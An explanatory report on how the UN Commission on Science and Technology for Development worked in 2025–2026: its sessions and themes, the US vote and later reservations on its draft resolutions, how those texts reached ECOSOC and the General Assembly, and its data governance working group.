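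Three invited speakers came next: Amir Lebdioui of the University of Oxford, Alice Abreu of the Gender Advisory Board and Kenny Shui of the Our Hong Kong Foundation. Under the concept note (UN CSTD, 2026), each had 15 minutes, and speakers from the floor had five minutes each. Twelve countries spoke from the floor, nine of them Commission members. They included China and the United Kingdom but not the United States.

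According to the Chair's statement, speakers asked for investment in infrastructure and skills, policies that governments can adapt quickly, and action on the concentration of technological power. They stressed that AI "is not a neutral technology". The statement mentions no disagreements and does not name the speakers, so it is a poor guide to where governments differed.

On Tuesday morning, the Commission held a panel discussion on WSIS, followed by a consultation on a "road map" for fitting the commitments of the Global Digital Compact into the existing WSIS follow-up. The UN Group on the Information Society, which coordinates the UN agencies in this field and which UNCTAD then chaired, had drawn up the road map at the General Assembly's request. Participants welcomed it but asked for more detail.

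In the afternoon the chair of the data governance working group reported on the group's progress, and the secretariat presented its technical cooperation work. Ghana, Mongolia, Mozambique and Uzbekistan described their work under the science parks project. Chinese and Nigerian institutes presented results from CropWatch, a programme that helps countries monitor their crops by satellite.

The rest of the week was mostly negotiation, with five of the ten half-day meetings on the timetable, from Wednesday morning to Friday morning, set aside for informal consultations on the draft resolutions. The Vice-Chairs from Brazil and Switzerland led the talks on the WSIS text, and those from Gambia and Estonia led the talks on science and technology. On Friday afternoon the Commission returned to plenary to act on the texts, elect the next Bureau, choose the theme for 2027 and approve the next agenda.

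Zhang, as Chair, then took the results to New York, where he addressed a UN forum on science and technology on 6 May and ECOSOC on 21 July. His ECOSOC briefing, *Report of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development* (Zhang, 2026), opened with an account of the round table.

### The Gender Advisory Board

The experts on the Gender Advisory Board advise the Commission on gender in science and technology policy. The board is funded by voluntary contributions rather than the regular UN budget, and it works for limited terms. In April 2025 the Commission recommended that ECOSOC extend the board's mandate for five years from 1 January 2026. According to UN CSTD, members approved the recommendation by 25 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, so 14 of the 43 members did not take part in the vote.

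Board members were prominent throughout the year. Agarwal had the main presentation on the panel's programme, Abreu spoke in the April debate on AI, and the Board commented on the data governance group's report. Their effect on the AI report is harder to see. Of its 14 recommendations, eight are to developing countries and six to the international community, and none mentions women or gender. The closest is a call to promote the participation of "underrepresented groups".

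### How the working year has changed

In resolution 2002/37, ECOSOC replaced the original two-week session every two years with annual sessions, which now last one week. Delegates still have about ten working days over any two years, but they can respond to events sooner. Since resolution 2006/46, the Commission has also had to fit the WSIS review into that week, without the extra days that the Group of 77 had wanted.

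Themes also now cover shorter periods. In 2005 ECOSOC decided that the Commission should work in two-year programmes, with policy analysis in the first year and practical implementation in the second. The theme for 2006 to 2008 was building an inclusive information society, according to UN CSTD's *Report on the ninth session* (2006). The Commission later turned to two themes a year, which was still the rule in 2025 according to eTrade for all's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, twenty-eighth session* (2025).

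| Annual session | Length | Themes | Panel before the session |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 2006 | 5 days | 1 | 3 days, Rabat, November 2005 |
| 2025 | 5 days | 2 | 2 days, Geneva, October 2024 |
| 2026 | 5 days | 1 | 1 day, Geneva, November 2025 |
| 2027 (planned) | 5 days | 1 | 1 day, Geneva, November 2026 |

The Commission has returned to a single theme but not to the two-year programme. A single theme could allow more time for discussion, but in 2026 the panel spent one morning on AI and the annual session spent one afternoon on it. The Commission invites governments to report on their policies, but it no longer has a set second year in which to ask whether they have acted on its advice on a theme.

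### The 2026–2027 cycle

In April 2026 the full Commission chose only one theme for the following year, "Data governance for development: from asymmetry to equitable stewardship", so the Bureau did not have to drop any. Data governance means the rules for collecting, sharing and using data. The "asymmetry" is between those who control data and those who do not. The Chair said the Commission would explore how fairer and more compatible rules could support sustainable development.

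UNCTAD scheduled the next panel for 6 November 2026 in Geneva, according to its *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 2026-2027 Inter-sessional Panel* (2026). A room timetable, UN CSTD's *CSTD 2026-2027 Inter-sessional Panel* (2026), had also reserved 5 November. However, UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026) shows the same chamber booked for that group on 4 and 5 November. The group's chair was to brief the panel on 6 November about the report the group was preparing for the General Assembly. The panel's findings are to go to the thirtieth session, planned for 19 to 23 April 2027.

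## How the 2025 and 2026 resolutions reached ECOSOC and the General Assembly

The Commission usually ends its annual session by adopting two draft resolutions, one on the follow-up to WSIS and one on science, technology and innovation. Each becomes a UN resolution only when ECOSOC adopts it, normally in July. In April 2025 the United States called for a vote, and members approved both drafts by 33 votes to 1. A year later the Commission adopted the two new drafts without a recorded vote, although four members put objections on record.

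### From draft to resolution

The Vice-Chairs lead informal talks on the drafts. These talks take about two days in a normal year, according to Konstantinos Komaitis, an Internet governance specialist, in the Atlantic Council's *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future of internet governance*. The Commission then acts on each text in its closing meeting.

The Commission writes the drafts in ECOSOC's name, so they open with the words "The Economic and Social Council". It prints them in the first chapter of its annual report, under matters that call for action by the Council. ECOSOC considers the report in its management segment, the part of its session in which it acts on the work of its subsidiary bodies. ECOSOC's *Draft Programme and Documentation* (2025) scheduled the Commission's report for a three-hour meeting on the morning of 29 July, along with the crime commission's report.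 The Commission's Chair introduces the report, delegations may comment, and the Council then decides on each draft in turn.

The Commission also recommends draft decisions, which are shorter texts on organizational matters. CSTD's *Report on the twenty-eighth session* (2025) contains five. One would have ECOSOC take note of the report and approve the next agenda, and another would extend the Gender Advisory Board. The other three would extend until 2030 the arrangements that let civil society groups, academic and technical bodies, and businesses take part in the Commission's work. ECOSOC has renewed its 2006 interim exception for NGOs without consultative status several times since 2008.

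### What the resolutions can do

Neither resolution binds States. The UN Charter empowers ECOSOC to make recommendations on economic and social questions, but governments may decline to follow them. Governments may also decline to follow General Assembly resolutions, which carry moral weight but no legal force, as the American public broadcaster VOA (2025) noted.

The verb at the start of a paragraph in a resolution shows what ECOSOC expects. In resolution 2026/13 on WSIS, *Assessment of the progress made* (2026), the Council "calls upon" governments, development banks and companies to find ways of paying for Internet connections in places that lack them, which is a recommendation. It "requests" the UN agencies in charge of the action lines to brief the Commission before every annual session, which assigns them work. It uses "decides" to set the Commission's own timetable.

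Requests to UN bodies have more practical effect than appeals to governments, since the agencies are expected to report back on a fixed date. For the Commission's 2027 session alone, ECOSOC wants:

- road maps for the action lines, with measurable targets and indicators;
- recommendations from a task force on how to finance digital development in poorer countries;
- a review of the statistics that countries use to measure access to technology and its effects;
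- news of how the UN Group on the Information Society is expanding its membership.

However, a request does not come with money. ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* quotes the Assembly's original invitation to the agencies to create the finance task force "within existing resources".

The resolution on science, technology and innovation is laid out differently, with separate recommendations for governments, the Commission and UNCTAD. In the 2026 draft, members invited countries to report to the Commission on their policies, including the difficulties they met, though countries face no penalty for not reporting. Members also encouraged UNCTAD to raise funds for more reviews of national innovation policy.

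### The voting rule

Each member of a functional commission has one vote. Under ECOSOC's rules of procedure for these bodies, a commission must vote on a proposal if any member asks it to, and a majority of the members present and voting decides. Only votes for and against count. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, another functional commission, applied the rule in March 2025 when it adopted a text by 46 votes to 1 with 1 abstention. CND Blog's *Plenary Friday morning session* (2025) records a reminder to delegates that members who abstain "are considered as not voting".

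One member can therefore force a vote but cannot block a text that most others support. If no member asks for a vote, the commission adopts the proposal without one. A member can still dissociate itself from a passage, declaring that it does not accept it, or reserve its position on particular words. Either step records the disagreement without changing the text.

The two years compare as follows.

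| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's action on both drafts | 11 April, 33 votes to 1 | 24 April, no recorded vote |
| Members with objections on record | United States | Brazil, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay |
| ECOSOC's action | 29 July | 21 July |
| Resolution on WSIS | 2025/18 | 2026/13 |
| Resolution on science, technology and innovation | 2025/19 | 2026/14 |

### The American vote of April 2025

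Komaitis writes that the United States had never before called for a vote in the Commission's two decades of reviewing WSIS, and that it had been one of the main supporters of adopting the text by consensus.

CSTD notes that the American delegate explained the vote but does not summarize the explanation. The delegation had set out its objections two days earlier, in the debate on WSIS. In *Review of the 20-year implementation of WSIS outcomes* (2025), the United States said it would no longer affirm the 2030 Agenda, the UN plan that contains the Sustainable Development Goals, "as a matter of course". It considered such programmes inconsistent with state sovereignty and wanted the WSIS review kept separate from them. It also suggested that the WSIS process concentrate on digital technology rather than make general references to climate change. It supported protecting women and girls but refused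 to endorse work promoting diversity, equity and inclusion policies which, in its view, demeaned people because of their race or sex.

The United States had announced its position on the 2030 Agenda in New York the month before, so the dispute extended beyond the Commission. Still, the WSIS draft contained much that it opposed. In one paragraph, members encouraged "close alignment" between the WSIS process and the 2030 Agenda, the link the United States wanted to remove.

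The American delegation thanked the secretariat for its 20-year review of WSIS and praised the multi-stakeholder model of running the Internet. It asked the UN to extend the mandate of the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to governments, companies, engineers and civil society. It also favoured closer coordination between WSIS and the Global Digital Compact, as long as this created no new budget obligations. Its larger worry was that the UN might become a central regulator of technology.

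The session report contains no statement by any other delegation on the American position, and it does not name the 33 members that voted in favour. Nine of the 43 members did not vote on the drafts. None of the American allies on the Commission, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, voted against either text.

Komaitis warned that the vote would do lasting damage. He argued that many developing countries care about the multi-stakeholder model only if it serves their development, so an American retreat from the development goals would push them towards China, which prefers government control of the Internet. The most immediate of these fears had not come true by December 2025, when the General Assembly agreed by consensus on the outcome of its WSIS review and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. It will take longer to see whether the United States has lost influence among developing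 countries, and a single vote in Geneva is little evidence either way.

The objections to the WSIS draft were not repeated in ECOSOC. The Council adopted it on 29 July 2025 by consensus and without discussion, according to CADE's *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation* (2025), an article from a civil society project on digital policy. The Council had also adopted the previous WSIS resolution, ECOSOC's *Assessment of the progress made* (2024), without a vote. ECOSOC considers an objection that failed in the Commission only if a State raises it again. The Council adopted the second draft on the same day, and it became ECOSOC's *Science, technology and innovation for development* (2025), in which the Council calls the Commission the UN's "torch-bearer" in the field.

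### The reservations of April 2026

In 2026, Guatemala, Paraguay and Ecuador dissociated themselves from paragraph 9 of the WSIS draft, on the digital divide between women and men. In that paragraph, members call for the full and safe participation of women and girls online, better education for them, and action against gender-based violence committed through technology. Paraguay also recorded its position on two paragraphs in connection with the 2030 Agenda. The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development lists these objections but does not give the reasons for them.

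Brazil's reservation concerned the draft on science, technology and innovation. Brazil objected to the words "voluntary" and "mutually agreed", which the draft used in three places to describe technology transfer. These words leave the owners of a technology free to decide whether to share it and on what terms. Developing countries have wanted firmer commitments since before the Commission existed.

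The United States made a general statement before the Commission adopted the WSIS draft, but this time the report shows no vote. A change of wording cannot fully explain this, because members still reaffirmed in the 2026 text that the success of the 2030 Agenda depends on wider access to technology, and they again asked for close alignment with the Agenda. The companion resolution, ECOSOC's *Science, technology and innovation for development* (2026), still cites the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement. The United States may have judged that a second heavy defeat would gain it nothing. It cannot call for a vote in 2027, because only members can do so and its term on the Commission ends this December.

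ECOSOC dealt with both drafts within minutes on 21 July. Zhang Xian introduced the Commission's report in a recorded video. The presiding officer then asked whether any delegation wanted to comment, first on the report and then on the drafts, and none did. An automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), which is not an official record, shows the Council adopting each text after the words "no objection". Nobody spoke afterwards. Paragraph 9 has the same wording in the resolution as in the Commission's draft, so the three dissociations did not change it.

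### A WSIS resolution every two years

The WSIS resolution had grown long through yearly negotiation. The 2025 version has at least 135 numbered paragraphs, many carried over from earlier years. Negotiators cut the 2026 version to 77 paragraphs, and in the last one ECOSOC decided that the Commission would review the resolution every two years from 2028, "unless otherwise agreed".

The Commission will still review progress on WSIS every year, but it will negotiate a new text less often. USCIB (2026), an American business association that attended the session, also understood the decision this way. The Commission will therefore not negotiate a WSIS resolution in April 2027 without a further agreement.

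The new schedule matches the reporting schedule. In 2025 ECOSOC asked the Secretary-General to report on WSIS every year. The General Assembly then asked for a report every two years, according to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-Level Meeting on WSIS+20*, and ECOSOC did the same in resolution 2026/13. The provisional agenda for the Commission's 2027 session accordingly keeps the item on WSIS but lists no report by the Secretary-General under it.

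Zhang presented the shorter text to ECOSOC as more relevant and more "action oriented". The change should also free negotiating time in a session of only five days. Its disadvantage is that the road maps, the recommendations on finance and the review of statistics are all due in 2027, when members have no WSIS resolution planned in which to respond. They could use the words "unless otherwise agreed" to negotiate one anyway, or wait until 2028.

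The resolution on science, technology and innovation remains annual, but members are trying to improve it by other means. In 2025 they recommended that the Commission consider holding informal consultations before the next session to make the text more efficient, and in 2026 they recommended continuing them. Both recommendations were on condition that the consultations preserve the "equilibrium reached in previous years", which limits how much members can cut.

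### How the texts relate to the General Assembly

The Assembly does not vote on the Commission's resolutions, but ECOSOC keeps it informed through an annual report. The two organs also receive some of the same documents. For example, the UN Secretary-General's report on WSIS for 2026, *Progress made in the implementation* (2026), has the double number A/81/62-E/2026/48, where "A" stands for the Assembly and "E" for ECOSOC.

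ECOSOC can send a text to the Assembly for adoption when it wants the backing of all member States. At the meeting of 21 July 2026, the chair of the crime commission explained that his commission's resolution on fraud was to go to the Assembly. The Commission on Science and Technology for Development addressed its two drafts to ECOSOC alone, so they became final there.

The Assembly negotiates its own resolutions on the same subjects in New York. On 15 December 2025 it adopted resolution 80/147, on science, technology and innovation for sustainable development. Delegates had worked on this subject in the Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, with their own facilitator. Denmark thanked the facilitator on behalf of the EU in the *EU Explanation of Position* (2025). On 17 December the Assembly concluded the 20-year review of WSIS with resolution 80/173.

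The Commission can still influence what the Assembly decides. In resolution 2025/18, drafted by the Commission, ECOSOC recommended the road map that the UN Group on the Information Society presented to the Commission in April 2026. The Assembly asked for such a road map only later, in paragraph 122 of resolution 80/173, its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). This sequence suggests that the Commission's proposal had some effect, but it was one contribution among many. In the same resolution, governments welcomed "the many inputs" to the review.

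The General Assembly also influences the Commission's work in Geneva. In the first paragraph of resolution 2026/13, ECOSOC urges the full implementation of Assembly resolution 80/173, and several of the tasks due in 2027 come from that resolution. The Assembly plans its next overall review of WSIS for 2035.

### A task from the Assembly: data governance

The Assembly sometimes gives the Commission a job directly. In resolution 79/1 of 22 September 2024, it adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. IISD's *Working Group on Data Governance at All Levels Established* says that in paragraph 48 of the Compact, the Assembly asked the Commission to set up a working group on data governance "at all levels as relevant for development". The group was to bring governments and others into one discussion and report to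 the Assembly by its 81st session. The report could recommend fairer data rules that work better across borders.

The Commission's Bureau settled the composition of the Working Group on Data Governance on 17 March 2025, after consultations. The group has 27 State members and 27 non-State members, which gives non-State participants a much stronger position than they have in the Commission itself. UN member States without a seat in the group can attend as observers, and its meetings are open to companies, academics and civil society. Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil chairs it. As Vice-Chair, Muhammadou Kah presented his *Progress Report by the Vice-Chair of the Working Group on Data Governance* (2025) to the intersessional panel of November 2025.

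The group has organized its report around four tracks:

1. principles of data governance;
2. interoperability, meaning the ability of different countries' data systems and rules to work together;
3. fair sharing of the benefits that data produce;
4. data flows, including those across borders.

The group scheduled work on the report into November 2026. The fifth meeting, on 2 and 3 March, was to focus on the report's structure and content, according to Digital Watch's *Fifth meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026). UNCTAD (2026) announced the seventh meeting, for 8 and 9 September, as a further step in preparing the report, and gave the same purpose for the eighth, planned for 4 and 5 November.

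The deadline allows this because the Assembly's 81st session opened in September 2026 and lasts until September 2027. Under the plan Zhang described to ECOSOC in July, the Commission will consider the report at its April 2027 session and the Assembly will receive it afterwards. That leaves less than five months for further changes. The Assembly also intends to review the Global Digital Compact at a high-level meeting in 2027, where governments could take up the group's recommendations.
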